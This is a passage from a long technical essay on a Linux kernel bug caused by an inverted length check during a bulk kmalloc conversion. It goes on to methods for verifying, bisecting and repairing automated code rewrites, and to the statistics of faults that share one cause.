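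Cook sent the conversion itself on 21 February. Torvalds's merge message includes Cook's list of test builds. Cook compiled the kernel for four processor architectures (x86_64, arm64, i386 and arm) with `allmodconfig`, a setting that includes as much of the kernel as possible. He compiled the default configuration for another 14: alpha, m68k, mips, parisc, powerpc, riscv, s390, sparc, sh, arc, csky, xtensa, hexagon and openrisc. These builds were a good test of whether the types matched, but none involved running the kernel.

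### Two odd warnings

Torvalds merged the conversion at about 2 p.m. Eastern time. He had looked at the diff and thought the new code was more readable. Reading the edits more closely would not have helped him find the fault, because the edits that led to it were correct.

At 3:17 p.m., Torvalds (2026) reported in the mailing-list thread *kmalloc_obj treewide refactor for v7.0-rc1* that he had gotten two warnings about networking functions when building the kernel with the Clang compiler. The warnings came from objtool, a program that checks compiled code. According to objtool, these functions never returned to their callers, although nobody had marked them as non-returning. There were no warnings without the conversion, and Torvalds could see no reason why any edit in the file should affect the compiled code.

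On a hunch, he undid the file's two `kmalloc_flex` edits, and the warnings disappeared. He then narrowed the cause to one edit, the third in the examples above. He suspected from the warnings that the compiler was producing garbage.

About two hours later, Torvalds had read the compiled code. A function that should have gone through a list of networks had shrunk to a few instructions, because Clang had removed most of it. He traced this back to the memory allocation:

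1. `kmalloc_flex` always printed a warning and returned `NULL`, so the function that starts up networking gave up early.
2. It therefore never reached the line that sets a variable called `dev_boot_phase` from 1 to 0.
3. No other code changed that variable, so Clang treated it as always being 1.
4. The function `register_netdevice` deliberately stops the kernel if `dev_boot_phase` is 1. As compiled, it therefore stopped the kernel every time and never returned.
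5. Objtool noticed that the function never returned and printed a warning.

The change was supposed to make Linux more secure, but Torvalds complained that it had left him with "a completely non-bootable machine". He thought that the macros (code that the compiler pastes in wherever their names appear) had become too complicated for Clang. He had earlier asked Cook to convert only the simple cases, and now he expected to revert everything.

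### An inverted check

Half an hour later, Torvalds found the actual mistake in the macro that checks the length. In this shortened copy, `FIELD_TYPE` stands for a longer expression that finds the type of the field:

```c
#define overflows_flex_counter_type(TYPE, FAM, COUNT) \
    (!overflows_type(COUNT, FIELD_TYPE))
```

The inner macro, `overflows_type`, is true if a number is too large for a type. The exclamation mark before it means "not" in C, so the outer macro was true whenever the number did fit. `kmalloc_flex` was written to match the outer macro's name, so it returned `NULL` when that macro was true.

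The mistake came from a renaming. In November 2025, in version 5 of Cook's patches, the macro was called `can_set_flex_counter`. In December, in version 6, it had become `overflows_flex_counter_type`. The new name means the opposite of the old one, but the macro still returned what the old name promised:

| Length requested | "Can set" should be | "Overflows" should be | The macro returned |
|---|---|---|---|
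| Fits in the field | true | false | true |
| Too large for the field | false | true | false |

The comment above the macro also described the old meaning. Cook explained that the comment and the logic agreed, but that he had chosen a confusing name and then used the macro wrongly. Anyone who compared the macro with its comment would therefore have found it correct. The check also failed in the other direction, because it would have passed a length too large for its field, and the function would have stored the wrong number.

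### Which kernels failed

When developers named the compiler in their failure reports, it was Clang. Cook reproduced the objtool warning with Clang 20, though it had not appeared in his other builds. Eric Biggers, another kernel developer, found that a kernel built with Clang 21.1.8 did not start. He spent some time searching the kernel's history for the cause before noticing that Torvalds had already fixed it.

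Biggers (2026) concluded that on 64-bit machines the flexible-array functions had always returned `NULL`, except in kernels built with a prerelease version of Clang 22. He attributed this to the kernel's code for older versions of Clang, which assumed the type `size_t` instead of looking up the field that stores an array's length. Because `size_t` is large enough for any length, the inverted check failed every time.

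This explains the older versions, but his exception for Clang 22 is doubtful. If the compiler does look up the field, an ordinary length will nearly always fit in it, so the inverted check fails too. The same applies to GCC, the other main compiler for Linux. By this reasoning, almost every flexible-array allocation should have failed with any compiler, and Torvalds also thought such a kernel should not have started anywhere. Biggers wasn't sure whether he had missed something. Single objects and ordinary arrays were unaffected because their functions do not use the check.

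### Why the earlier tests missed it

A function that always returns `NULL` compiles without errors or warnings. Most callers already have code to handle running out of memory, since that can happen at any time, and the compiler cannot detect that this code will now run on every call. Cook's 18 builds could therefore reveal mismatched types but not this fault.

He had also booted kernels that included the conversion, and was surprised that they had worked. For the last few weeks, though, he had mostly just compiled them, because he was looking for type mismatches. He gave no dates for the earlier tests. If he ran them before the renaming, they presumably used a version in which the check worked.

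Biggers suggested another reason. The conversions to `kmalloc_flex` had never been in linux-next, the test tree where developers normally put work planned for the next release so that other people can try it. Cook replied that `kmalloc_flex` itself had been there for the whole development cycle. That gave little protection, because the compiler does not check the body of a macro until some code uses it, and the conversion was the first large-scale use of `kmalloc_flex`.

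The conversion was so large that Cook had never sent it to the mailing list. Instead, he had put a few snapshots on the kernel's servers for 0day, an automatic service that builds and tests kernel code. 0day found some new type mismatches during the cycle but never emailed him about this fault. Other developers had little chance to find it either. Laight (2026) did not remember seeing the patch, and Uytterhoeven (2026) discovered the edits in files he maintained and had to search for the discussion.

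Putting the full set of edits into linux-next would have been hard, because they touched thousands of files that other people were changing at the same time and would have caused conflicts everywhere. Cook called the lack of testing there a risk of every change to the whole kernel, though he allowed that he might have missed a way to do it. Putting just a few dozen converted calls to `kmalloc_flex` into linux-next would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, since the function failed for ordinary lengths.

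### The wrong suspect

A real bug in Clang made the fault harder to recognise. The kernel used a compiler feature called `__builtin_counted_by_ref` to look up the field that stores an array's length. While testing the conversion, Cook discovered that one unusual use of this feature made Clang crash. The bug dated from Clang 19. Switching the feature off for versions before 22 delayed the conversion slightly, and he sent it the next day.

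So when Torvalds reported strange output from Clang, he wondered about "another clang bug", and Cook assumed that the same feature was to blame again. After finding the exclamation mark, Torvalds wrote that Clang had never been at fault, because it had correctly compiled source code that made no sense.

Clang helped expose the fault because its optimiser followed the effects of the `NULL` through several functions and produced code strange enough for objtool to flag. Torvalds called this luck. With a compiler that optimised less, he might have learned of the fault only when his computer failed to start, and he would then have had to search thousands of edits for the cause.

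The workaround for the real Clang bug also needed correcting, because it listed 22.0.0 as the first fixed version. Chancellor (2026) pointed out that the fix arrived in 22.1.0, so some early builds of Clang 22 could still crash.

### The repair

Before anyone had spotted the exclamation mark, Cook proposed removing the check from `kmalloc_flex`. Torvalds did this and also deleted the exclamation mark from the macro. His commit changed a few lines in two header files. Recompiling the kernel then fixed every converted call, without further edits to the call sites.

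Along with the bug, the repair removed a safety check, so `kmalloc_flex` now stores a length without checking that it fits. Torvalds did not want that kind of check in a basic allocation function. He wrote that if developers ever needed it, it should go into the code that stores the length. The commit did not change the documentation, which still described the function as refusing a length that was too large.

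The fix also left the misleading comment above the corrected macro. Three days later Stoakes (2026) ran into the same warning and worked out that the exclamation mark should not be there, then realised he was using an old copy of the file. He pointed out that the comment was still wrong, and Cook replied that he was working on it.

### A fault in the edits themselves

On 23 February, Roeck (2026) reported that user-mode Linux, a version of the kernel that runs as an ordinary program, no longer compiled. The conversion had changed two calls in one of its drivers. This is the first of them, with a shorter name for the number of items:

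```c
// before
irq_req_buffer = kmalloc_array(SIZE, sizeof(struct io_thread_req *), GFP_KERNEL);
// after
irq_req_buffer = kmalloc_objs(struct io_thread_req *, SIZE, GFP_KERNEL);
```

The driver's author had declared `irq_req_buffer` as a pointer to a whole array, while `kmalloc_objs` returns a pointer to the array's first item. Both pointers hold the same address, so the old code worked. But C treats them as different types, so the compiler rejected the assignment.

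In this case `kmalloc_objs` worked properly, but the edit was wrong for the call site. The script did not check that the variable's type matched the new function's return type. Cook had relied on the compiler to check this, and it did in every configuration he built. He admitted that he had missed user-mode Linux and sent a proposed fix the same day.

This type mismatch was much easier to deal with than the inverted check. It affected one driver, and the compiler's error message gave the file, the lines and the two types. The inverted check produced no compiler error and could stop a kernel from starting. The one disadvantage of type mismatches is that each needs its own correction.

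### Removing the default argument

After the repair, Torvalds made `GFP_KERNEL`, the flag for ordinary memory requests, the default, because he had counted that about 90% of the new calls used it. `kmalloc_obj(*aper)` would now mean the same as `kmalloc_obj(*aper, GFP_KERNEL)`, so he began removing the argument from the calls.

He did this on the evening of 21 February, a few hours after he nearly reverted the whole conversion. The first conversion had just changed all these lines, so editing them again right away would cause no extra conflicts with other people's work.

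For calls that fitted on one line, Torvalds used `sed`, a program for replacing text, and called the method "mindless brute force". The pattern was narrow, and he could easily check the result because every edit only deleted the same few characters. Missing a call did no harm, since the longer form was still valid.

Calls that ran over several lines were harder to convert. Torvalds wrote a short semantic patch for them, but Coccinelle stopped with an internal error while processing `trace_events_hist.c`, a file from the kernel's tracing system. Torvalds thought his script was probably to blame and admitted he was not very good at Coccinelle. He went back to `sed` for the simpler cases and left a few hundred calls unchanged. This time he booted the kernel as well as building it.

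Cook wrote a different semantic patch for the remaining calls. Leaving out the full list of function names, it reads:

```
@gfp@
identifier ALLOC = {kmalloc_obj, kmalloc_objs, kmalloc_flex, ...};
@@
ALLOC(...
- , GFP_KERNEL
)
```

The three dots inside the call match any arguments, so Coccinelle did not have to analyse them. The script changed 415 files. According to his commit message, Cook built and booted the result with both GCC 15.2.1 and Clang 20.1.8. The script edited both of the faulty calls, but he tested only on x86_64, which would not have revealed the type error in user-mode Linux.

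Laight noticed that Torvalds's first draft of the macro for the new default silently ignored any extra argument. A programmer who wanted ten objects but mistyped `kmalloc_objs` as `kmalloc_obj` in `kmalloc_obj(*p, 10, GFP_KERNEL)` would have requested one object, with the number 10 as its flags. Such a mistake in a shared macro would not damage existing calls, but it would remove a check from every future call.

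Torvalds called the whole conversion a "disaster", though he had enjoyed reading the first few hundred edits and thought the code looked better. He estimated that there were about 15,000 edits, and he was tired of them long before the end.

### Later fixes and a second script

Kernel developers can add a "Fixes" line to a repair, naming the commit that caused the problem. Torvalds listed both the conversion and the commit that introduced the macro when he repaired the inverted check. His repair seems to be the only later fix that cites the conversion, although he also merged more `kmalloc_obj` fixes from Cook on 26 February. This is mild evidence that the other edits are sound, but developers do not always add the line, and a fault in a driver for rare hardware could take years to appear.

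The conversion also made older kernels harder to maintain. Fixes written after February often use the new functions, which older versions lack. In July, Biggers proposed adding the functions to version 6.12, as he had already done for 6.18, so that such fixes would apply more cleanly. He left out the code that fills in an array's length.

In June 2026, Joe Perches proposed a similar script, modelled on Cook's, for `devm_kmalloc`, which drivers use to allocate memory that the kernel frees automatically along with the device. On 24 June, Perches (2026) wrote that the script would change more than 8,000 calls in more than 5,000 files and asked for comments, having received none in nine days. Julia Lawall, one of Coccinelle's developers, replied that she had been planning to try it that evening and asked whether he was worried that the change was too big. He answered, "Not really." There seems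 to be no later public record of how her test went or of a decision to run the script on the kernel.

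## Finding a faulty rule and correcting its copies

Torvalds found the kernel's inverted check partly because one compiler happened to produce strange code. More deliberate methods of finding a faulty rule examine the rule before it runs, examine its edits, or run the edited program. Each method misses faults that another would catch.

### Proving a rule correct

The most thorough check covers every possible input to a rule, and compiler developers have taken this approach furthest. LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, contains hundreds of small rules called peephole optimizations, which replace a few instructions with more efficient ones. One of them applies when a program flips every bit of a number `x` and then adds 3,333. Flipping the bits gives `-x - 1`, so the rule replaces both steps with a single subtraction, `3332 - x`.

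Peephole optimization rules edit the compiler's internal form of a program instead of its source code, but they have the same parts as any rewriting rule. *Practical Verification of Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, 2018) calls them "a persistent source of compiler bugs".

Alive, a tool released in 2015, tries to prove such a rule correct. The user writes the rule in a notation close to LLVM's own. Alive turns it into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here, those values are inputs for which the old and new code give different results. If none exist, the rule is correct. Otherwise, Alive prints the inputs as a counterexample. In *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, Lopes, Menendez and colleagues translated more than 300 of LLVM's rules into Alive's notation and found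 that eight were wrong.

One of the eight simplified a shift followed by a division:

```
if C is divisible by (1 << n):
    (x << n) / C    becomes    x / (C / (1 << n))
```

The expression `x << n` moves the binary digits of `x` left by `n` places, which multiplies `x` by 2 to the power `n`. With `x` = 5, `n` = 2 and `C` = 12, the old code computes 20 / 12 and the new code computes 5 / 3. Both give 1 after discarding the remainder.

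The rule goes wrong when `1 << n` is too large for the number's type. A signed four-bit number can hold values from -8 to 7. If `n` is 3, then `1 << n` should be 8, but the four bits `1000` stand for -8. Here is what happens when `x` is -1 and `C` is -8:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| First step | -1 << 3 = -8 | -8 / (1 << 3) = -8 / -8 = 1 |
| Second step | -8 / -8 = 1 | -1 / 1 = -1 |

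The precondition does not prevent this, because -8 is divisible by -8.

The same fault exists for 32-bit numbers, but only when `n` is 31, `C` is the lowest possible number and `x` is -1. That is one combination out of about 590 quintillion, so a tester who picked values at random would almost certainly miss it. A solver does not need to try the combinations one by one, and the four-bit version has only 1,024 of them.

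Alive checks each rule for every width up to 64 bits, because a rule that is correct at one width can be wrong at another. Replacing `x + x` with `x << 1` is fine for 32-bit numbers but not for one-bit numbers, since LLVM does not define a shift by the full width of a number. A rule that involves numbers of two different widths has many more cases to check. *Alive2*, by Lopes and Regehr, shows a two-line rule for which the tool checked 2,016 combinations of types.

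The new code may behave differently from the old code where the old code's behaviour is undefined. In C, behaviour is undefined when a signed integer grows too large for its type, so the compiler may assume this never happens. LLVM can therefore replace `x + 1 > x` with "true", although a machine that wraps around from the largest number to the smallest would give "false" for the largest `x`. Alive accepts this rule because it only requires the new code to match the old wherever the old code's result was defined, and to add no undefined behaviour. A checker that required identical results for every input would reject many good rules.

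A proof also depends on its assumptions. Many of LLVM's preconditions use other parts of the compiler, for instance to check whether a number is a power of two, and Alive assumes the results are correct. Similarly, if somebody had proved Cook's rule for the kernel conversion correct by assuming that `kmalloc_flex` worked as documented, the kernel would still have failed.

Lopes and colleagues translated LLVM's rules from C++ into Alive's notation, so a proof also doesn't cover mistakes that exist only in the C++. To avoid this, Alive can generate the C++ from the checked rule. LLVM's developers also began to use the tool on new rules. By monitoring proposed changes, Lopes and colleagues kept dozens more bugs out of the compiler.

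### Checking what the rule did

Alive2, its successor, checks results instead of rules, which avoids the translation. It uses a method called translation validation, in which it compares a function before and after LLVM has optimised it, and either proves that the new version is acceptable or shows inputs for which it isn't. Alive2's developers ran it on LLVM's unit tests, the small programs the project used to test its optimisations, and reported 47 new bugs. LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared in 2021. The work also led to eight corrections to LLVM's language reference, which was unclear in places about what instructions were supposed to do.

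Checking results covers all the optimiser's code, including parts nobody has written down as rules. But each proof applies to one function, so a faulty rule goes undetected if no function in the test set triggers it. Alive2 also checks only a limited number of loop iterations and stops without a result when it runs out of time or memory. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) accepted these limits because they wanted the tool to work without human help and raise no false alarms.

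One way to get a better test set is to generate every small program. In *Alive2 Part 2*, Lopes and Regehr recall an earlier experiment that found several bugs using functions of three instructions each. The number of programs grows quickly. A reader commenting on *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases* put the number of generated functions at 44.8 million and asked how many were necessary.

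Proving a rule correct would be much harder for Java or Python than for LLVM's arithmetic instructions, which have short definitions. A Java refactoring can depend on inheritance, exceptions and the order in which a program creates objects. JRRT's developers used formal methods and still released a tool with behaviour bugs.

A small function inserted by a rule, such as Trellix's path check, is more realistic to test. A tester could create six folders side by side, using every name of one or two letters that contains only `a` and `b`. Pairing each folder with every target, including itself, gives 36 pairs. The check should accept a target only if it is the same folder, but it wrongly accepts four others, such as `/ab` for the folder `/a`. The test would run in a fraction of a second.

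To write the test, though, the tester needs a separate source for the right answer. Someone who used `commonprefix` to calculate the expected results would find nothing wrong. The test would also miss the problem with symbolic links, because the function only compares text and doesn't check the disk.

### Compilers and formatters

Compiling the edited code is the easiest way to check a bulk change. It needs no test inputs and covers code that no test runs, but only in the configurations somebody builds. It finds misspelt names and mismatched types, but misses any edit that produces valid code with the wrong meaning.

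A formatter can do better because it should change nothing except the layout. Black, a widely used formatter for Python, parses each file before and after formatting and compares the two syntax trees. Suppose that a fault in Black removed the parentheses from this line:

```python
balance = total - (fees - refund)
balance = total - fees - refund
```

Both lines are valid Python, so loading the file would not reveal the mistake. But in the first tree the program subtracts `refund` from `fees`, and in the second it does not. Black would detect this difference, report an error and leave the file unchanged. This check slows Black down, and the `--fast` option skips it.

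Black's documentation lists three differences that the comparison allows. One is in the spacing of docstrings, the descriptions that programmers put at the top of functions. The formatter tidies this spacing, so a program that prints its own docstring could print slightly different text after formatting. The comparison also can't detect most lost comments, because Python's syntax tree leaves them out.

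This method cannot be used directly in other rewriting tools, because most rules are meant to change the tree. 2to3, for example, would have rejected its own correct edits. A weaker version works for a simple rule, such as one that renames `close` to `disconnect`. A checker can change the new name back in a copy of the edited tree and compare the copy with the original. Any remaining difference is an accident, such as a deleted line. But if the rule also wrongly renamed the window's method, the checker would change that back too and miss the error.

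For some edits, a team can compare the compiled programs instead. When Torvalds removed `GFP_KERNEL` from thousands of calls, the new default should have given the compiler the same code as before. Identical machine code would have been strong evidence that the edits were safe. However, a kernel also stores some line numbers, so a safe edit that joins two lines can still change the compiled kernel.

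### Comparing behaviour

When an edit changes both the syntax tree and the machine code, the remaining way to check it is to run the program. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, because the old version's outputs serve as the expected results, so the method is well suited to old code that nobody fully understands.

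Its weakness is the choice of inputs. The Go modernizer `appendclipped`, which replaces one way of copying a slice with another, shows how narrow a difference can be. If a program copies a list of tags and then sends it as JSON, the old and new versions produce this output:

| Tags | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| `nil` | `null` | `null` |
| Empty, but not `nil` | `null` | `[]` |
| `"go"` | `["go"]` | `["go"]` |
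| `"go"`, `"json"` | `["go","json"]` | `["go","json"]` |

A tester could try a million lists with one or more tags and find no difference. A test with no tags might also miss the difference if it used `nil`. The million matching results are no evidence about the second row, because what makes the two versions differ there does not affect the other rows.

A team can measure which edited lines its tests run. If a test never runs an edited line, passing that test is no evidence that the edit is correct. But running the line is not enough to verify the edit, since every row of the table runs the same line.

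Tools such as SafeRefactor generate inputs automatically, and a company can record real requests and replay them on the code before and after the rewrite. Recorded requests contain odd cases that testers would not think of, but they leave out events that happen once a year. They also rarely include attacks, so they would have been of little use in testing Trellix's patch.

The tester must also decide which results to compare. A test that counted the copied tags would get zero for both versions in the second row and so show no difference. Comparing everything turns up too many differences, because timestamps and random numbers vary between any two runs, and people have to filter these out to see the differences that matter.

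### Reading the rare edits first

A bulk change usually contains far fewer kinds of edit than edits. A reviewer can take advantage of this by replacing the names in each edit with a placeholder and counting the forms that remain. Suppose that the renaming of `Connection`'s method makes 5,000 edits to calls:

| Form before the edit | Number of edits |
|---|---|
| `NAME.close()` | 4,120 |
| `NAME.NAME.close()` | 861 |
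| `NAME().close()` | 17 |
| `super.close()` | 2 |

The last two edits deserve attention first. A programmer normally writes `super.close()` in a subclass with its own `close`. If the rule renamed the method in `Connection` but not in the subclass, a call to `disconnect` would run the parent's method and skip whatever the subclass's `close` does, such as saving unsent messages.

Google's global approvers do something similar when they let software accept the expected edits and read the rest themselves. Grouping doesn't require anyone to predict the edits, so it can also reveal cases the rule's author never thought of.

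The method works badly when the fault is in the common form. Trellix inserted the same check everywhere, so grouping would have produced one enormous group, and a reviewer would have had to notice the mistake in that one example. The method also cannot separate sites that look alike. `c.close()` and `w.close()` both become `NAME.close()`, so they fall into the same group unless the form includes each object's type. Similarly, grouping the kernel's edits by the variable's declared type would have made the faulty edits to user-mode Linux stand out, because a pointer to a whole array is unusual there.

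### Searching for the guilty site

Sometimes a test fails after a tool makes thousands of edits, and nobody can tell which edit is responsible. Version control systems can search a project's history for the commit that broke a test, but when all the edits are in one commit, the search can only identify that commit. The next step is to search among the edits within it.

Russ Cox, a longtime leader of the Go project, described a way to do this in *Hash-Based Bisect Debugging in Compilers and Runtimes* (2024). Go's developers used it when they changed the meaning of loop variables in version 1.22. Consider this loop:

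```go
for _, name := range names {
    tasks = append(tasks, func() { fmt.Println(name) })
}
```

The loop stores a function for each name, to run later. In older versions of Go, all the functions shared a single variable `name`, so when they ran, each printed the last name in the list. Since version 1.22, each iteration has its own variable, and each function prints a different name. The compiler in effect applied a new rule to every loop without anyone editing the source code.

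Most programmers had wanted the new behaviour, but some tests passed only because of the old one. For example, a test might loop over twenty cases but, because every iteration shared one variable, check the last case twenty times. After the change it checked all twenty, and some failed. The programmer then had to find the loop responsible, which could be in a library someone else had written.

The search tool can look for it only if the compiler can apply the new meaning to some loops and not others. According to Go's documentation for the search library, a program must, among other things, accept a pattern that selects a set of changes and give each change a unique ID, usually a hash of its file and line number. A hash is a random-looking number calculated from text, and the same text always gives the same number. The search tool then selects changes by the last binary digits of their hashes.

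This small example has 16 sites, each with a different four-digit binary hash from `0000` to `1111`. Real hashes are much longer. The faulty site is `0110`, but the tool has not identified it yet.

| Run | Sites with the new behaviour | Number of sites | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | Passes |
| 2 | All | 16 | Fails |
| 3 | Hash ends in `0` | 8 | Fails |
| 4 | Hash ends in `00` | 4 | Passes |
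| 5 | Hash ends in `10` | 4 | Fails |
| 6 | Hash ends in `010` | 2 | Passes |
| 7 | Hash ends in `110` | 2 | Fails |
| 8 | Hash is `0110` | 1 | Fails |

The first two runs confirm that the change causes the failure. Each later step splits the suspect sites in half, and the tool reports the file and line of the last one left.

Run 5 is needed even though the sites ending in `00` have just passed, because a failure can require two sites together. Suppose the code at `0110` writes a date in a new format and the code at `1011` reads it. The test passes if only one of the two changes, so it passes with the eight sites ending in `0` and also with the eight ending in `1`. When both groups pass, the tool keeps the sites ending in `1` switched on while it searches those ending in `0`, and finds `0110`. It then keeps `0110` on and searches the sites ending in `1` until it finds `1011`.

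Each step halves the number of suspect sites, so the method works well for large changes. For 20,000 sites it needs about 15 steps of one or two runs each. If a run takes ten minutes, the search finishes unattended in about five hours.

Numbering the sites from 1 to 20,000 would also allow a binary search, but the numbers are awkward to assign because a compiler usually processes many files at once, and no part of it handles them all in order. The compiler can, however, calculate a site's hash from the file name and line number alone. The short hash pattern is also easier to pass around than a list of thousands of sites.

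The idea goes back to delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller published in 1999. Zeller started with a working version and a failing version of a program, and had a computer apply different subsets of the changes between them until it found a minimal set that still caused the failure. In one case, it took a few hours to find the single change responsible among 178,000 changed lines in the GDB debugger. Many of the subsets produced programs that did not compile, so the algorithm allowed for a third result besides pass and fail.

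The same problem affects source rewriting. If a rule renames a method and its calls, a program with the new declaration and some of the old calls will not compile. A programmer can treat such edits as one unit, or keep both names defined until the search is over. The kernel's memory-allocation edits would have been much easier to search, because each call works in its old or new form whether or not the other calls have changed.

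Bisection also needs a failing test, and that test must fail every time the faulty site is included. If it passes by luck in one run, the tool discards the half that contains the faulty site and searches the wrong half.

A shared fault makes the search easier in one respect, because many sites trigger the failure and the tool needs to find only one. If both halves contain such sites, the tool finds a failure in whichever half it tries first. The developer must still examine that site to work out whether the rule, the inserted code or a called function is wrong. In the kernel, for example, the search would have led to a correct call of `kmalloc_flex`.

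### Rerunning the rule

Once the developers have found the mistake, they need to correct it everywhere the tool copied it. If the change hasn't yet gone into the main codebase, they can fix the rule and generate all the edits again.

Afterwards, the old code is no longer in the current files, but version control still has it. A team can use the old version to calculate a repair. Take 2to3's conversion of `types.StringTypes`:

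```python
if type(x) in types.StringTypes:    # original
if type(x) in str:                  # faulty rule
if type(x) in (str, bytes):         # corrected rule
```

The team runs the corrected rule on a separate copy of the original code and compares the result with the faulty rule's output. The differences from all the files form a patch, which the team then applies to the current code.

This works as long as people have not edited the affected lines. If somebody has changed the condition to `if x and type(x) in str`, the patch no longer applies and version control reports a conflict, which a person can resolve. Code that has moved to another file is harder to correct because the patch may not find it. The patch also does not cover new code that programmers modeled on the faulty lines.

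A worse case is a fault that someone has already worked around. Suppose a rule made a function return prices in cents instead of euros, and a colleague who noticed wrong totals on an invoice added a division by 100 elsewhere. If the team now repairs the function, the invoice will show a hundredth of the right price. If the two edits are in different files, version control will not report a conflict. Repairing the code also does not correct any wrong prices that the program has already saved.

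### Writing a second rule

If the original code is missing or has changed too much, the team can write a rule that matches the bad output. For example, `type(x) in str` raises an error whenever it runs, so no correct Python program contains it, and a second rule can safely replace it wherever it appears.

Other faulty output looks exactly like good code. 2to3 turned both `basestring` and `unicode` into `str`, so a converted program may contain this line in hundreds of places:

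```python
if isinstance(title, str):
```

Only some of these tests should also accept bytes. The original code used different names for the two kinds of test, and the conversion removed that difference. A second rule that changed every line would break the lines that were already right. The only reliable way to separate them is to look at the old version of each line, if the project still has it.

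Even when the bad output is easy to recognise, the second rule may match code that the first one never touched. Ruff labels its replacement of `commonprefix` unsafe for this reason. A team can reduce the risk by applying the second rule only to lines from the faulty commit, which version control can usually identify. The rule can also miss copies of the fault. In pyLoad, the leftover copy of the faulty check had a slightly different function name from the corrected one, so a search for the exact name would have missed it.

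Repairing by hand makes sense when there are few places to fix or each needs its own decision. Cook fixed the two calls in user-mode Linux this way. With thousands of places to fix, people get tired, disagree about odd cases and overlook files. The code is then harder to repair automatically later, because there is no longer one bad form to search for.

None of these methods works well once the copies are in other people's repositories. Trellix could have corrected its skeleton in a minute, but it could not change the projects that had merged the old one, so it would have had to send a second round of pull requests. Even if maintainers had accepted these at the 40% rate that Leitschuh saw, 60% of the faulty copies would have remained. Some maintainers had also renamed or adapted the function, so a script that looked for the original text would have missed some copies.

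### Keeping the script with the commit

To rerun a rule, a team needs the exact version it ran the first time, which is easy to lose. A programmer may write a one-line script, run it and close the window without saving it, leaving only thousands of changed lines.

The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, avoid this with what they call a scripted diff. The programmer puts the script in the commit message, between two marker lines:

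```
scripted-diff: Rename close to disconnect

-BEGIN VERIFY SCRIPT-
sed -i 's/\bclose\b/disconnect/g' $(git grep -l close src/net)
-END VERIFY SCRIPT-
```

The project's automatic checks then run the script on the code as it was before the commit and compare the result with the commit. If they differ by even one character, the check fails. According to Bitcoin Core's *Developer Notes*, reviewers can therefore verify that the script does exactly what it is supposed to do. A reviewer who trusts the check can read one line of script instead of thousands of edits, knowing that nobody has added a change by hand. But the check does not show that the script is right. The script above would pass even though it would also rename the window's method.

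The script is also useful when other people change the code while a scripted diff awaits review. Normally, the programmer would have to merge the two sets of changes and resolve any conflicts. laanwj (2019), in *doc*, suggested discarding the old edits and running the script again on the new code. This avoids conflicts and also changes any places added in the meantime. The result still needs review, because the script may change new places that it should leave alone. For the same reason, Bitcoin Core advises programmers to limit a script to the folders where they expect replacements.

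When a fault turns up later, the developers can find every past script with one search of the project's history. They can correct the faulty one, run it on the old code and calculate the repair as described above. Cook put his Coccinelle script in the kernel source, which offers much the same advantage.

A script may not give the same result years later. *Historical scripted-diff failures (trivial)* (Sjors, 2024) describes a March 2024 rerun of all 313 of the project's scripted diffs. Six failed, though none of them had damaged the code and several had only small mistakes in the commit message. One of the six used a formatting program that had presumably changed since 2020. Two more sets of scripts passed on Ubuntu but not on a Mac. A team that wants to repeat an edit exactly should therefore record the versions of its tools as well as the script.

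Another of the six, from 2021, had worked by accident. It was supposed to add `total_` to a variable's name and then, in a separate step, to a longer name that contained the first one:

```
unspendables_unclaimed_rewards
m_unspendables_unclaimed_rewards
```

The script searched for plain text without requiring whole words, so the first step, meant for the shorter name, also changed the longer name that contained it. When the later step searched for the longer name, it found nothing, and the script printed an error. The final code was still correct because the accidental edit matched the intended one.

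The project's automatic check had accepted this commit because it ignored errors in the script and checked only the result. In June 2026, hodlinator (2026) showed in *lint* that a commit passed the check even though its script was a meaningless word. The commit changed no files, and neither did the failed script, so the results matched. The developers merged a correction the same day, but it detected an error only in a script's last command. The next day, maflcko (2026) proposed a stricter version that stops at the first error, and the project scheduled it for release 32.0.

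## The arithmetic of faults with a shared cause

Two bulk changes can have the same number of faults on average and still carry very different risks. Suppose that a team needs 10,000 edits and can get them in one of two ways:

- **Case A:** people make the edits by hand. Each edit has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, regardless of what happens at the other sites.
- **Case B:** a tool makes the edits with one rule. There is a 5% chance that the rule is wrong, and a wrong rule breaks 2% of the sites.

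In case A, the average is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 faults. In case B, a wrong rule causes 200 faults, and 5% of 200 is also 10. The averages hide how different the results are:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faults | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 44 |
| Chance of a flawless run | 1 in 22,000 | 95 in 100 |
| Chance of more than 20 faults | 1 in 600 | 5 in 100 |

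The standard deviation measures how far a result typically lies from the average. In case A, about 96% of runs have between 4 and 16 faults, so the team can plan for roughly ten repairs. In case B, every run has either no faults or 200, so no run has close to ten.

Reliability engineers use a similar model for machines. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes a version in which occasional shocks hit the whole system, and each working component then fails with a fixed probability. Components can also fail on their own between shocks. A real bulk change probably has both kinds of fault, since a bad merge can cause a fault at a single site even when the rule is correct.

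### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a team has made ten bulk changes, each with a new rule and 10,000 edits, and nobody has found a fault. If the edits were independent, as in case A, this would be very strong evidence that faults are rare. By a common rule of thumb, the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is probably below 3/n. For 100,000 clean edits, that is 0.003%, or at most 0.3 expected faults in the next run of 10,000.

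In case B, the chance of ten clean runs in a row is 60%, and the next run still has ten faults on average. The team has tested ten rules, and the number of edits each rule made adds almost no evidence. If one rule in 20 is wrong, the chance of an unbroken series of clean runs falls below 5% only at the 59th run.

The record is stronger evidence if the team has run the same rule ten times on similar code. If the rule broke 2% of sites, each run would have caused about 200 faults, and somebody would probably have noticed. But the record is a reason to trust only that rule, on the kinds of code it has already been run on, and not a new rule from the same team.

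Finding one fault also tells a reviewer more in case B. In case A, the reviewer should still expect about ten others. In case B, the expected total rises from 10 to 200, and once somebody has worked out what kind of code the rule mishandles, a search can usually find the other 199. Suppose each fault has a 1% chance of prompting a complaint in the first week. In case A, there is about a 10% chance of any complaint, and a complaint would probably lead to one repair. If the rule in case B is wrong, there is an 87% chance of at least one complaint, which could lead to the repair of all 200 sites.

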